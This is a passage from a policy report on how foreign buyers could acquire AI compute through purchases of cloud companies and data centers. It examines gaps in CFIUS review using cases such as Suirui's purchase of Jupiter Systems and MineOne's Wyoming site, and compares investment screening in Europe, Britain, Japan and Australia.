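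The timetable also affects the fourth premise of the loophole argument, that a buyer could use the chips before a government undid the deal. A buyer that files and waits can't use the chips during the review, but one that closes without filing can start a 90-day training run immediately. If CFIUS discovers the deal after 30 days and the process takes the full 120 days, the President's order would come on day 150, two months after the run finished. CFIUS can impose interim measures during a review, and did so in a few cases in 2025. To guard against this kind of buyer, it would have to impose them within weeks and bar the buyer from using the chips, not just from moving them.

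### Compute deals inside and outside CFIUS's reach

The table applies these rules to a private Chinese developer. The "US cloud company" owns Nvidia chips but does not design or build hardware.

| Deal | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| All of a US cloud company | Yes | Only on the broad reading |
| All of a US company that designs AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| 13 percent of a US cloud company, with one of seven board seats | Only if it is a TID US business | Only on the broad reading |
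| A secured loan to a US cloud company | Normally not until default is near | Not for an ordinary loan |
| A new US data center far from sensitive sites | No | No |
| A new US data center close to a listed military base | Yes, as real estate | No |
| A Malaysian cloud company with no US business | No | No |
| Only the Malaysian branch of a US cloud company | No | No |

**A minority stake with a board seat.** On the narrow reading, CFIUS has no authority over the 13 percent stake if the company holds little personal data. The stake alone gives the investor no computing, but the investor could also buy computing as a customer. CFIUS generally has no authority over ordinary purchases from a US business, even very large ones. In one example, a foreign company signs a long-term contract to buy a manufacturer's entire annual production of armored personnel carriers, and CFIUS cannot review it.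 A contract for all of a cloud company's computing looks similar. CFIUS would have a better case if the contract and the board seat together let the investor decide whom else the company could serve.

CFIUS cannot review a foreign loan by itself, even if the lender takes the company's shares or equipment as security, according to the lending rule on FindLaw. It accepts a filing once an actual or imminent default creates a significant possibility that the lender will gain control. It can review the loan earlier if the terms give the lender rights that normally belong to shareholders, such as appointing directors or sharing in profits. The rule also exempts bank syndicates in which the foreign lenders have little power.

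If Speedmatrix had been an American company, CFIUS therefore probably could not have reviewed Apex's pledge when the two companies signed it. The refundable deposits might have changed this if they gave Apex power over Speedmatrix's decisions. Treasury argues that lenders have time to make any mandatory filing because they usually must take a deliberate step before they own the collateral. This argument works for an ordinary bank, but a lender that wanted the chips could have been using them as a customer for years before the default.

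Starting a new business, known as a greenfield investment, does not count as acquiring a US business. A Chinese firm can therefore hire staff, build a data center and order chips from an American supplier, and CFIUS has no authority over the project unless the site is sensitive. The firm needs no export license either. On paper, it could gain more this way than from any takeover, because it could keep ordering the newest chips. In his 2025 investment policy, President Trump promised to work with Congress to "strengthen CFIUS authority over 'greenfield' investments."

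In practice the firm would need a willing chip supplier, a large electricity connection and a state that allowed the project. Arkansas prohibits certain foreign parties from controlling data centers. Florida bars public utilities from knowingly supplying power to large facilities that "foreign entities of concern" own or control. Construction also takes time, so the firm might still prefer to buy a cloud company that is already running.

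CFIUS can review a foreign firm's purchase of a start-up that has hired staff, written business plans and rented an office, even if the start-up has barely begun operating. A data center developer with a team and a portfolio of projects therefore counts as a US business, but an empty site that a foreign firm buys to build on does not.

Under the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020), CFIUS can review purchases and leases of certain land, including sites near military bases, even when there is no business on it. The zone extends one mile from many installations and up to 99 miles from some. Treasury added 59 installations in November 2024. CFIUS therefore has authority over some new data centers, but only because of their location. Filing is voluntary, and a developer could avoid this authority by choosing another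 site.

A foreign company with no branch, subsidiary or fixed place of business in the United States is not a US business, even if it exports goods to American customers, according to an example in FindLaw's *U.S. business*. The same is probably true of a Malaysian cloud company that serves Americans over the internet, so CFIUS could not review a Chinese developer's purchase of it.

If the foreign company has an American branch, that branch is a US business, and CFIUS can review the deal at least as far as it concerns the branch. The buyer could try to avoid review by leaving the branch out of the purchase.

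The same is true of the US-headquartered operator in Malaysia, which looked like the most attractive target there because its chips arrive without license conditions. CFIUS can review the deal if the developer buys the whole American company. But according to an example in the regulations, it cannot review an American company's sale of a branch located entirely outside the United States. An American cloud company could therefore sell its Malaysian data center to a Chinese buyer without CFIUS review. If the buyer bought the machines themselves rather than shares in a separate subsidiary, the sale would probably be an in-country transfer and need an export license.

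### Trusted investors and the Gulf states

CFIUS's most favorable status is "excepted investor," which Treasury first offered to qualifying investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. CFIUS can review takeovers by these investors, but not minority investments that don't give them control. The conditions for the status are strict. For example, any foreign shareholder with 10 percent or more of an excepted company generally has to come from one of the approved countries.

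The Gulf states do not have this status, although their state investment funds are among the largest backers of American data centers. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 full notices between 2023 and 2025, almost as many as Japanese investors. Because governments own these funds, buying a controlling stake normally leads to the longer investigation, and a 25 percent stake in a TID US business can require a filing.

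A state fund can reduce its exposure to CFIUS by investing passively. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) describes state funds that become limited partners, which supply money to an investment fund while a general partner makes the decisions. Under CFIUS's rules, a limited partner with 49 percent of a fund has no control if the general partner decides everything, but does if it can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. The amount of Gulf money in a deal therefore doesn't show how much influence the investor has, let alone whether it can use the chips.

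In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, which calls for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries. The process is open to state funds, but investors must avoid partnering with foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The policy's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

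Treasury plans to do this through the Known Investor Program and published proposed criteria for it in February 2026. An investor would need at least three recent CFIUS filings and expect to make another within a year. It could not be headquartered in an adversary country or have violated a mitigation agreement in the past five years. The criteria are not formally limited to particular countries (Cleary Gottlieb, *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026), so a Gulf fund that invests often could qualify. The fast track was not yet available in September 2026, when an official expected it to begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026).

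Under the Known Investor Program, investors would give CFIUS information about themselves before they had a deal to file, so that it could start its review sooner (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). The program would not exempt anyone from review, and Treasury has not promised to shorten the legal deadlines.

There is a good case for making reviews faster. CFIUS eventually approves more than 90 percent of the deals it reviews, and examining the same Abu Dhabi fund from scratch each time takes staff away from riskier buyers. Delays have also worsened. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that a government shutdown from February to the end of April 2026 left a large backlog, and that reviews involving mitigation have slowed especially. Data centers need a lot of capital quickly, and a seller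 may prefer a slightly lower American bid to months of uncertainty. Even Swift and Soh, who criticize the program, accept that it could let CFIUS concentrate on more dangerous deals.

### Whether Gulf investors could pass on chips or access

The main worry about Gulf ownership of compute is that a Chinese company might end up using that compute. Existing law covers some ways this could happen. A Gulf owner would need an export license to ship chips from Virginia to China. If it sold the Virginia company to a Chinese developer, CFIUS could review the sale, because its authority covers sales between foreign owners.

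Renting is harder to stop. Once CFIUS has cleared the Gulf fund's purchase, the company could rent its chips to a Chinese developer over the internet. The rental is not an investment, and the November 2026 export rule on remote access does not appear to cover data centers inside the United States. An American-owned company could do the same, but a foreign owner with business interests in China may have more reason to take such a customer. When it reviews the purchase, CFIUS can also set conditions that it has no power to impose on an American owner.

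The proposed criteria for known investors would do little to prevent this, because they mainly concern the investor's ownership, staff and record. Companies and citizens of adversary countries could own up to 25 percent of a known investor, and adversary governments and listed organizations up to 10 percent. Up to half of its employees could work in adversary countries. Investors would also have to disclose partners and business exposure in those countries, and where they get their hardware and software, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. These disclosures might reveal a close relationship with a Chinese cloud company, but not necessarily who will use the computing in the next data center the fund buys.

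Swift and Soh propose excluding investors from more countries, including countries that help adversaries obtain export-controlled technology. They cite Singapore and Turkey as places where intermediaries arrange sales of sanctioned oil. However, excluding whole countries would be a crude way to control access to chips. It would slow every Singaporean investor because of what a few traders did, but would not affect a fund from an approved country that rented chips to the wrong customer.

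A mitigation agreement could address the problem more directly. CFIUS already uses agreements that require government approval for later changes of ownership, or that transfer a foreign investor's voting rights to a trustee so that the investor keeps the profits but not control. For a cloud company, CFIUS could add a ban on renting to Chinese-owned customers, or require a security officer to approve every customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing. CFIUS does not publish the terms of these agreements, so it may already be doing this.

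Such conditions would have to last as long as the company had useful chips. The America First Investment Policy, however, favors specific steps that a company can complete within a set time over permanent obligations. That works for a task like removing equipment, but a cloud company can take on a new customer at any time. If the restriction on customers ended after three years, the company would be free to rent out any chips it had bought in the meantime, and the safe harbor would make it difficult for CFIUS to reopen the deal.

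## What blocked and unwound deals show about enforcement

A foreign buyer that closes a US deal without telling CFIUS can expect to keep the company for well over a year. Between May 2024 and January 2026, presidents ordered the sale of three acquisitions that had closed without a filing, and each buyer had held its purchase for at least 20 months. The fourth premise of the loophole argument is that a buyer could use the chips before a government undid the deal, and each of these buyers had enough time for at least six consecutive 90-day training runs. But none of the three acquired AI chips, and CFIUS might move faster if it believed a training run was under way.

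### Six deals

The table compares six well-known cases. The last column shows how many complete 90-day training runs would have fit between the closing and the order.

| Target | Buyer | Closed | CFIUS involved from | Order or forced sale | Closing to order | 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice Semiconductor | Canyon Bridge | Never | Before closing | September 2017 | None | 0 |
| Imagination | Canyon Bridge | November 2017 | Not involved | No US order | No US limit | No US limit |
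| Rain AI (a stake) | Prosperity7 | Early 2022 | Not public | By November 2023 | Up to about 21 months | Up to 7 |
| Wyoming mining site | MineOne | June 2022 | August 2022 | May 2024 | 23 months | 7 |
| Emcore's chip business | HieFo | April 2024 | Not public | January 2026 | 20 months | 6 |
| Jupiter Systems | Suirui | February 2020 | March 2024 | July 2025 | 64 months | 21 |

None of the six targets was an AI data center operator, and neither was any other company or site in the presidential orders up to January 2026.

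### Lattice and Imagination

Canyon Bridge was a private equity firm in California whose money came from a Chinese state-owned investor. In November 2016 it agreed to pay about $1.3 billion for Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company that designs programmable chips. They filed with CFIUS, then withdrew and refiled to gain time. President Trump blocked the deal on September 13, 2017. Because the companies had waited for clearance, Canyon Bridge never controlled Lattice.

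Nine days later, Canyon Bridge announced that it would buy Imagination Technologies for £550 million. Imagination is a British company that designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. It also owned MIPS, an American processor business, which would have given CFIUS authority over part of the deal. Imagination sold MIPS to an American investor, and Canyon Bridge bought the rest in November. A Chinese buyer of a foreign cloud company could leave out an American branch in the same way.

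Both targets design chips but don't run large numbers of them, so neither is much like a cloud company. A new owner could have learned a lot about chip design over several years, but the purchase would not have let it train a large model. The two deals are more useful as evidence about buyers. CFIUS stopped Canyon Bridge from buying Lattice, but the firm still had its money and quickly spent it in a country where screening was weaker at the time.

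### Rain AI, MineOne and Emcore

In early 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain AI, a Californian startup designing AI chips modeled on the brain. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. There was no presidential order, so without press reports the public might never have heard of it. The case suggests that CFIUS regards AI chip design as sensitive even when the investor is not Chinese. But the case involved only a stake in a young company with no large fleet of chips.

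The MineOne case is the closest to a purchase of compute. MineOne was a British Virgin Islands company with mostly Chinese owners. In June 2022 it bought land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which operates nuclear missiles, and installed bitcoin-mining machines there. *The New York Times* later reported that Microsoft, which has a data center nearby, had warned CFIUS about the site in August 2022, about two months after the purchase. President Biden did not order MineOne to sell the land until May 13, 2024, about 21 months after that warning.

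Although a mining site resembles an AI data center, with halls of specialized processors and a large power supply, mining machines can perform only one kind of calculation and are useless for training models. Biden's order concerned the risk of spying on the base and gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land. This remedy would work badly against a buyer of AI chips, because the buyer could move the machines to a new site elsewhere in the United States, and CFIUS has no authority over a new data center far from sensitive locations.

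In April 2024 HieFo, an American company controlled by a Chinese citizen, paid about $3 million for the chip business of Emcore, which made components for fiber-optic equipment. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the business within 180 days. Kirkland concludes from this order that CFIUS will also pursue purchases of selected assets, not just of whole companies. That matters for compute because a buyer might prefer to acquire one working data center rather than its whole operator. Like the buyer of a cloud company, HieFo obtained working equipment and the staff to run it, but the equipment made optical components.

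### How Suirui kept Jupiter Systems for six years

The Jupiter case is the best documented of the six because it ended up in court. Jupiter Systems, a Californian company with about 30 employees, makes the processors that run large video walls in control rooms. Its customers include every branch of the US military. Suirui, a videoconferencing company in Beijing, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million, according to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026). Suirui announced the purchase publicly in a Chinese securities filing in January 2020, a month before closing, but neither company told CFIUS. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Suirui considered the deal too small to report and the possible compliance costs too high.

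The next table divides the following six years into stages. Most of the dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Closing to CFIUS's first contact | February 28, 2020 to March 27, 2024 | 1,489 |
| First contact to formal review | March 27, 2024 to April 7, 2025 | 376 |
| Formal review to presidential order | April 7 to July 8, 2025 | 92 |
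| Order to lawsuit | July 8, 2025 to February 9, 2026 | 216 |
| Lawsuit to court-appointed manager | February 9 to May 26, 2026 | 106 |

Every stage took longer than a 90-day training run. Even if CFIUS had contacted Jupiter on the day the deal closed, the later stages would have left Suirui in charge for 790 days.

Much of the delay came from negotiation. CFIUS asked for a filing in March 2024, and the companies submitted one in October. CFIUS sent more than a dozen sets of questions, and the companies routinely asked for more time. In December, CFIUS told them that Suirui's ownership endangered military and infrastructure systems that used Jupiter's products. It proposed a mitigation agreement that would have made Suirui a passive owner and restricted its access to Jupiter's systems, but the companies refused. In January 2025, CFIUS rejected their filing because their answers had come late,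 and they declined to file again. CFIUS could have opened a review itself at any point, but waited until April.

The presidential order gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter Systems. A Jupiter representative told AVNetwork that such sales normally take six to twelve months and that the company's CFIUS team had never seen one completed in 120 days (*Suirui International Required to Divest 2020 Acquisition of Jupiter Systems*). CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026.

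China's government probably slowed the sale too. Suirui's founder told US officials that after each meeting with them, he reported to the Chinese authorities. Jupiter's operations director testified that Suirui didn't think Beijing would approve a sale to an American company. Suirui turned down an American bid of less than $10.5 million, according to court filings, although the bidder describes only exploratory talks. A Chinese owner of a US cloud company could face the same pressure from Beijing, or use it as an excuse for delay.

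The Justice Department's suit was the first to enforce a presidential order of this kind. On May 26, 2026, a federal judge transferred control of Jupiter to a receiver, a court-appointed outside manager. Suirui had argued that the government's long delay showed there was no urgent danger. The judge disagreed, and also found that CFIUS had given the companies enough information to defend themselves, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026).

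The judge did not require proof that Suirui had misused Jupiter's technology, because Suirui's control of the company was itself the risk. In a future case about compute, the government might therefore not need to prove that a buyer was training a model, which would be difficult from outside the data center. The decision should also make the next case faster, since government lawyers will not have to argue all of these points for the first time.

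Suirui has appealed. On June 3 the district court refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal, so Suirui still owned Jupiter but did not run it. In August, The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II* (2026) reported that Jupiter was close to bankruptcy, that its bank balance had recently been below $1 million, and that the only rescue offer came from Suirui. The sale had not happened more than a year after the president's order.

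### What Suirui could do before the order

A late order matters less if the owner has changed little by then. Jupiter's former sales chief described Suirui as a distant owner, and for the first few years most of Jupiter's American business continued as before. But Suirui revived a dormant subsidiary in Shenzhen, which went from no staff in 2020 to 33 in 2023 and applied for 11 Chinese patents. Jupiter's products contained two parts from China before the sale and more than 20 by January 2025. The former sales chief attributes the increase to Jupiter's decision to start selling monitors.

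Accounts differ on whether Suirui obtained Jupiter's software code. Jupiter's former chief executive, Sidney Rittenberg Jr., says Suirui's founder asked for the code and he refused. He resigned in late 2023, after the founder called a board meeting to demote him. The former sales chief, who calls himself loyal to Rittenberg, says Suirui then got access to the entire system. Jupiter's operations director told the court that Suirui had not sought the code. When asked in court about a possible breach through Jupiter's products, a CFIUS official said she could not answer without revealing classified information.

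The order required Suirui to destroy or hand over any Jupiter source code and other intellectual property it held, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025). As with model weights, it would be very hard to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

The order also told Suirui to stop using certain nonpublic information immediately. For a cloud company, an immediate ban on access would matter far more than the deadline for selling, but someone has to enforce it inside the company. Jupiter's chief executive, Jay Xia, was still a Suirui employee. Jupiter said it cut off his access to its systems soon after the order, but he remained chief executive until the receiver suspended him ten months later. At a cloud company, a manager in his position might also choose who holds the administrator accounts.

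### The same timetable for a cloud company

If a Chinese developer bought a Virginia cloud company without filing and CFIUS discovered the deal after 30 days, the legal timetable would put the order on day 150. At Jupiter, 468 days passed between first contact and the order. At that pace, the order for the cloud company would come on day 498.

This difference affects how much training a small cluster can complete. A cluster of 12,000 H100s could not match the training compute of Claude Opus 4 by day 150, but could exceed it by day 498, with about 2 × 10^26 operations. Slow enforcement therefore partly makes up for a small number of chips. The benefit is limited, because the frontier would have advanced by then and a developer would rather not wait 16 months for one model.

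CFIUS could act much faster than it did with Jupiter by opening a review on the day it makes contact and imposing interim measures at once. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, CFIUS imposed such measures while reviewing two of the notices filed in 2025. Under a rule that took effect in December 2024, it can also set deadlines for companies to respond to a proposed mitigation agreement, which makes it harder for a buyer to stall.

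The government also had reasons to be patient with Jupiter that would not apply to an ordinary cloud company. The armed forces depended on Jupiter's products and could have lost a supplier if the government had intervened clumsily, as they still may because of the receivership. CFIUS was also worried about what Suirui might do in the future. If officials believed that a Chinese developer was already 30 days into a training run, they would know that a slow negotiation would defeat the purpose of intervening.

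But nobody has tested this faster procedure on AI chips. If the owner ignored CFIUS, the government might also need a court order, which took 106 days from the filing of the suit in the Jupiter case. A judge would probably act faster in an emergency, but the whole process would still have to finish within the weeks remaining in the run.

### How CFIUS finds unreported deals

CFIUS calls a deal that nobody reported to it a non-notified transaction. Treasury has a dedicated office that looks for them. Its leads come from other agencies, public tips, classified intelligence, the press, Congress, commercial databases and companies that report themselves.

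In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions and investigated 90 of them to decide which deserved an official inquiry. It opened 62 inquiries, generally by writing to the companies to ask about the deal. It requested a filing in nine cases, and in two others the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request. Kirkland gives these figures for four years.

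| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full notices | 286 | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Short declarations | 154 | 109 | 116 | 140 |
| Notices withdrawn | 88 | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Deals abandoned after withdrawal | 12 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Inquiries into unreported deals | 84 | 60 | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 11 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Filings made after contact, without a request | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

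Over the four years, CFIUS opened 282 inquiries, and 63 of them (22 percent) led to a request or a voluntary filing. The rest presumably involved deals that were harmless or outside its authority. The narrowing from thousands of deals to 90 is harder to interpret. A good analyst could quickly dismiss most foreign purchases because they are harmless, but CFIUS doesn't publish its reasons or any later check of how many dangerous deals it dismissed by mistake.

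The takeover of a cloud company would probably attract more attention than Jupiter's sale did. Even a company with 12,000 H100s would cost more than $1 billion, and the trade press would cover a purchase of that size. A buyer that wanted the chips for itself would also have to push out the existing customers, who would have good reason to complain, as would lenders with a say over changes of control. In Wyoming, a neighboring company raised the alarm within about two months of the purchase.

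CFIUS would learn from most of these leads that a company had been sold, but they would be less useful for discovering that an apparently American buyer was acting for a Chinese developer. A developer that bought through a nominee might therefore escape notice for much longer, at least until the customers began to leave.

### Abandoned deals and penalties

In 2025, parties withdrew 61 CFIUS notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because CFIUS could find no way to resolve the security risk or the parties rejected its conditions, and three for commercial reasons. The president prohibited only two deals that year: Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which later went ahead under a mitigation agreement, and Suirui's purchase of Jupiter.

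CFIUS therefore stops more deals in private than the president does in public. With a few exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what the parties tell it, including the fact that they have filed. The president must announce his decision, so an order against the buyer of an AI data center would be public. If a Chinese developer instead withdrew its bid for a cloud company after CFIUS objected, the public might never learn of it. Any of the seven deals could have been such a bid.

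CFIUS rarely imposes penalties. It disclosed five in 2024, four for breaking mitigation agreements and one for false statements in a filing. It disclosed none for 2025, although Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* cautions that this doesn't mean there were none. CFIUS formally found that parties in two cases had failed to make a mandatory filing. It made only 40 visits to check compliance with mitigation agreements, down from 79 the year before. Kirkland attributes the decline mainly to the government shutdowns.

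If a cloud company that only runs Nvidia's chips is not a TID US business, CFIUS can't fine a private buyer for closing without a filing. The buyer's main financial risk is then a forced sale. That could be expensive, especially if customers had left, but the buyer would still get something for the company's chips and power contracts. Suirui received an expression of interest that may have exceeded the price it had paid.

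### Whether screening deters buyers or misses them

The lack of a public case about an AI data center fits two explanations. Chinese developers may not have tried to buy American cloud companies because they expected CFIUS to block the deal, or some may have bought one through an intermediary without anyone noticing.

There is some evidence for deterrence. Chinese buyers submitted 33 notices in 2025, but Kirkland estimates that these involved at most about 15 separate deals, because many were repeat filings. In 2025, CFIUS reviewed only eight Chinese deals for companies with critical technologies, down from 16 in 2024. Philip Ludvigson, a former CFIUS official, says that companies know more about investment screening now than they did in 2020, when Suirui bought Jupiter.

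These figures count only the deals that CFIUS reviewed. A drop in them could mean that Chinese companies had stopped trying to buy American technology, or that more of them had stopped reporting their purchases. Jim Secreto, another former CFIUS official, told The Wire China that the private sector "rolls the dice all the time" on whether CFIUS will call.

Law firms mostly draw the opposite lesson from the Jupiter case. Freshfields says that trying to slip a risky deal past CFIUS is unlikely to be worthwhile, and Regulatory and Compliance (2026), a blog by the law firm Proskauer, describes the suit as a warning to buyers who resist. These firms sell advice on CFIUS filings, but they are probably right about their own clients, who want to keep what they buy and eventually resell it at a profit. Few of those clients would be happy to lose a company after three months. A developer that only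 wanted one training run would care much less about keeping the business.

The Jupiter case also supports the view that CFIUS misses deals. CFIUS took four years to contact Jupiter, even though the company supplied the US military and its Chinese buyer had publicly announced the purchase. CFIUS has since hired more staff to find such deals. It reached the MineOne and Emcore deals sooner, which might suggest that detection has improved.

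That improvement may be smaller than it looks, because recent deals that will take a long time to find are not yet in the data. Suppose five Chinese buyers close unreported deals at the end of 2024, and CFIUS finds one at the end of each following year. The average time to discovery is three years, but at the end of 2026 only two of the deals would be known, and their average would be a year and a half. Any real deals from 2024 that CFIUS has missed so far are likewise left out of the current average.

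Secrecy probably makes the time between discovery and remedy look longer than it usually is. Suirui's case became public because the company fought CFIUS at nearly every step. Freshfields points out that owners who agree to sell usually do so faster and without any announcement. The typical owner may therefore lose its company much sooner than Suirui did. But a determined developer would have strong reason to fight as Suirui did, so its case could take as long.

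There are also very few public cases. Fenwick's *And Then There Were 10* (2025) counts the Jupiter order as the tenth of its kind, and The Wire China counts it as the seventh time a president had unwound a deal. With so few cases and such different targets, an average time to remedy would be a poor guide to the next one. A better estimate would require CFIUS to publish, without naming companies, two figures that its annual report omits, which are how long after closing it discovers unreported deals and how soon afterward the foreign owner loses access.

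## Investment screening outside the United States

CFIUS cannot review the sale of a cloud company without American operations, so any review has to come from a country where the company does business. The second premise of the loophole argument is that no other law reliably provides for review of the change of owner. This looks false in Germany, Japan and Australia but is largely true in Malaysia and Singapore. British ministers plan changes that would make such review reliable in the United Kingdom. Governments that review these deals focus mostly on data and continuity of service, and less on the computing power a buyer would gain.

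### Who has to be told

Suppose a private Chinese developer buys all of the imaginary cloud company with 12,000 H100s. Since 20,000 of these chips draw about 25 megawatts, the company's chips need about 15 megawatts, not including cooling. The table shows whether each of eight countries would require the developer to report the deal on security grounds.

| Country | Must the buyer report the deal? | Stake that triggers a report | Size threshold |
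|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably | 10 percent of votes | 3.5 megawatts |
| Netherlands | Probably not | 30 percent of votes | 50 megawatts |
| United Kingdom | Not yet, unless the company serves certain public bodies | More than 25 percent | None |
| Japan | Probably | 1 percent if listed, any stake if not | None |
| Australia | Probably | Usually 10 percent for sensitive businesses, 20 percent for others | Price, for businesses that are not sensitive |
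| Singapore | Only if the government has designated the company | 5 percent | None |
| Malaysia | No general duty | None | None |
| United Arab Emirates | No general duty | None | None |

### Germany and the Netherlands

Gao (高, 2026) gives the German and Dutch thresholds in *算力即控制权* ("Computing Power Is Control"), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that draws on interviews with lawyers at Freshfields. Both match national law. Germany's 3.5-megawatt threshold comes from its rules on critical infrastructure, and a non-European investor generally has to report a purchase of 10 percent of the votes in a company that operates it. The Dutch figures come from a 2020 law on control of telecommunications companies, which also requires Dutch and other EU buyers to report.

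By the same power figures, 3.5 megawatts, the German threshold, would run about 2,800 H100s, almost four times the 760 at which BIS considers computing "significant." The threshold is low enough to catch any cluster that matters for frontier training.

The Dutch telecommunications law sets its reporting threshold at 50 megawatts, enough to run up to 40,000 H100s. That many chips could match the training compute of Claude Opus 4 in less than four months. A Chinese developer could buy a slightly smaller Dutch operator, or take 29 percent of a larger one, without having to report it under that law.

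The Dutch rule also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, the electrical capacity of companies that provide data center services. Many cloud companies rent space from such a provider instead of running their own building, so the landlord could be above the threshold while the tenant that owns the chips is outside the rule. Buying rather than building is also more attractive in the Netherlands than elsewhere because the government has barred new hyperscale data centers above 70 megawatts since 2022, as Gao reports.

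### The British plan to cover every third-party data center

Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires buyers to get approval before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas of the economy. Reed Smith notes that completing such a deal without approval is a criminal offense, and the purchase is legally void. At present the category for data infrastructure mainly covers companies that serve certain public bodies, so a company that rents chips to banks and universities would usually fall outside it.

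The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), a response to a public consultation, would extend the category to all third-party data centers and to certain cloud and managed service providers. As of March 2026, ministers planned to put the necessary legislation to Parliament later that year. "Third-party" appears to exclude a company that runs a data center only for itself, such as an AI developer with its own cluster, but a separate category covers many AI developers.

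Several respondents wanted the British plan to set a minimum size for data centers. Ministers refused because a small site can be critical, and because one buyer could assemble a large holding from many sites below the limit. The second reason applies directly to compute. A developer could buy ten Dutch operators of 40 megawatts each without crossing the Dutch threshold, but under the British plan it would have to report every purchase.

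Respondents also suggested thresholds based on computing power for the AI category, but the UK government did not include any in the changes it listed in reply. British officials would therefore learn that a foreign buyer wanted to buy a cloud company, though the rule as written gives them no particular reason to ask how many chips the company had.

Ministers already have a second power that doesn't depend on these categories. If they suspect a security risk, they can "call in" for review almost any purchase that gives the buyer control or material influence, up to five years after it closes. Like CFIUS, they first have to know about the deal.

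### The EU regulation of 2026

EU countries decide for themselves whether to block a purchase, and until recently some had no screening law at all. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) acknowledges that these gaps let problematic investors use those countries as a gateway to the rest of the EU. Every member must now set up a screening system, with a first review of at most 45 days. The regulation also covers purchases a foreign company makes through an EU subsidiary, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by buying through a company in Luxembourg.

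The regulation applies in full from January 17, 2028, according to Paul, Weiss. It exempts deals that close by then, which gives buyers a reason to hurry, although national laws still apply in the meantime. After that date, governments must be able to review completed deals that nobody reported. According to Arthur Cox, they will have between 15 months and five years to do so, depending on the country and the case.

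All EU members will have to screen foreign investments in a common minimum set of sectors, including AI and digital infrastructure, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). The regulation's list of technologies covers companies that design or make chips, as well as technology for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk." EU law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

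The threshold of 10^25 operations measures computing, but it applies to models that have already been trained. A cloud company with 12,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 24 days, yet it would not fall under the AI heading just because a new owner could train such a model on its chips. It also does not design or make those chips. Whether every EU country must screen the company's sale will therefore depend mostly on how those countries define digital infrastructure.

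The regulation defines influence more broadly than American law in one respect, because an investor can qualify by materially affecting a company's decisions through contracts, including through the leverage of a supplier relationship. If a Chinese customer paid a European cloud company billions in deposits, as Alibaba's unit Apex reportedly did with Megaspeed, a government could argue that the customer had made an investment and not just bought computing. This would still be hard to argue, because the definition also requires a lasting link and participation in management or control.

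### Japan and indirect purchases

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act already requires foreign investors to report many purchases in advance. According to Mondaq, legislation in 2019 lowered the reporting threshold for listed companies from a 10 percent stake to 1 percent. Unlisted companies in sensitive sectors have no minimum threshold. These sectors include information processing services, so a cloud company would normally be covered.

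The act mainly covered direct purchases of shares in Japanese companies, as Freshfields explains. This gap matters for compute companies because they often belong to a holding company in another country. For example, a Chinese developer could gain control of a company running a data center near Tokyo by buying its Singaporean parent, without directly buying any Japanese shares.

The Japanese parliament passed an amendment in May 2026 that will close much of this gap. Reviews will cover purchases of 50 percent or more of the votes in a foreign company that holds interests in a Japanese one, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Authorities will also be able to order a sale when a security concern emerges in a deal that needed no advance notice. Most of the changes take effect within a year of the amendment's promulgation on June 5.

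*The Act Partially Amending the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Finance, adds that the amendment clarifies how officials can attach risk mitigation measures to a deal. Officials will work with a new interagency panel modeled on CFIUS, but Cabinet Orders still have to settle the details, according to Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026). According to Baker McKenzie's summary, a 45 percent stake in the Singaporean parent would fall below the new threshold, even if it gave the buyer practical control.

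### Australia's two tests

Australia requires investors to give notice when they acquire a stake in a "national security business," generally of 10 percent or more, regardless of price. The category includes companies that store or process data for the government or for other critical infrastructure. A company whose cluster is used only to train AI models might not qualify.

A Chinese takeover of a company with 12,000 H100s would probably need Australia's approval even if the company were outside the sensitive sectors, because Australia also reviews large takeovers in general. The threshold for private Chinese buyers outside those sectors is around A$1.5 billion (about US$1 billion), and the company would cost at least that much at CoreWeave's price per chip. State-owned buyers have to report regardless of price.

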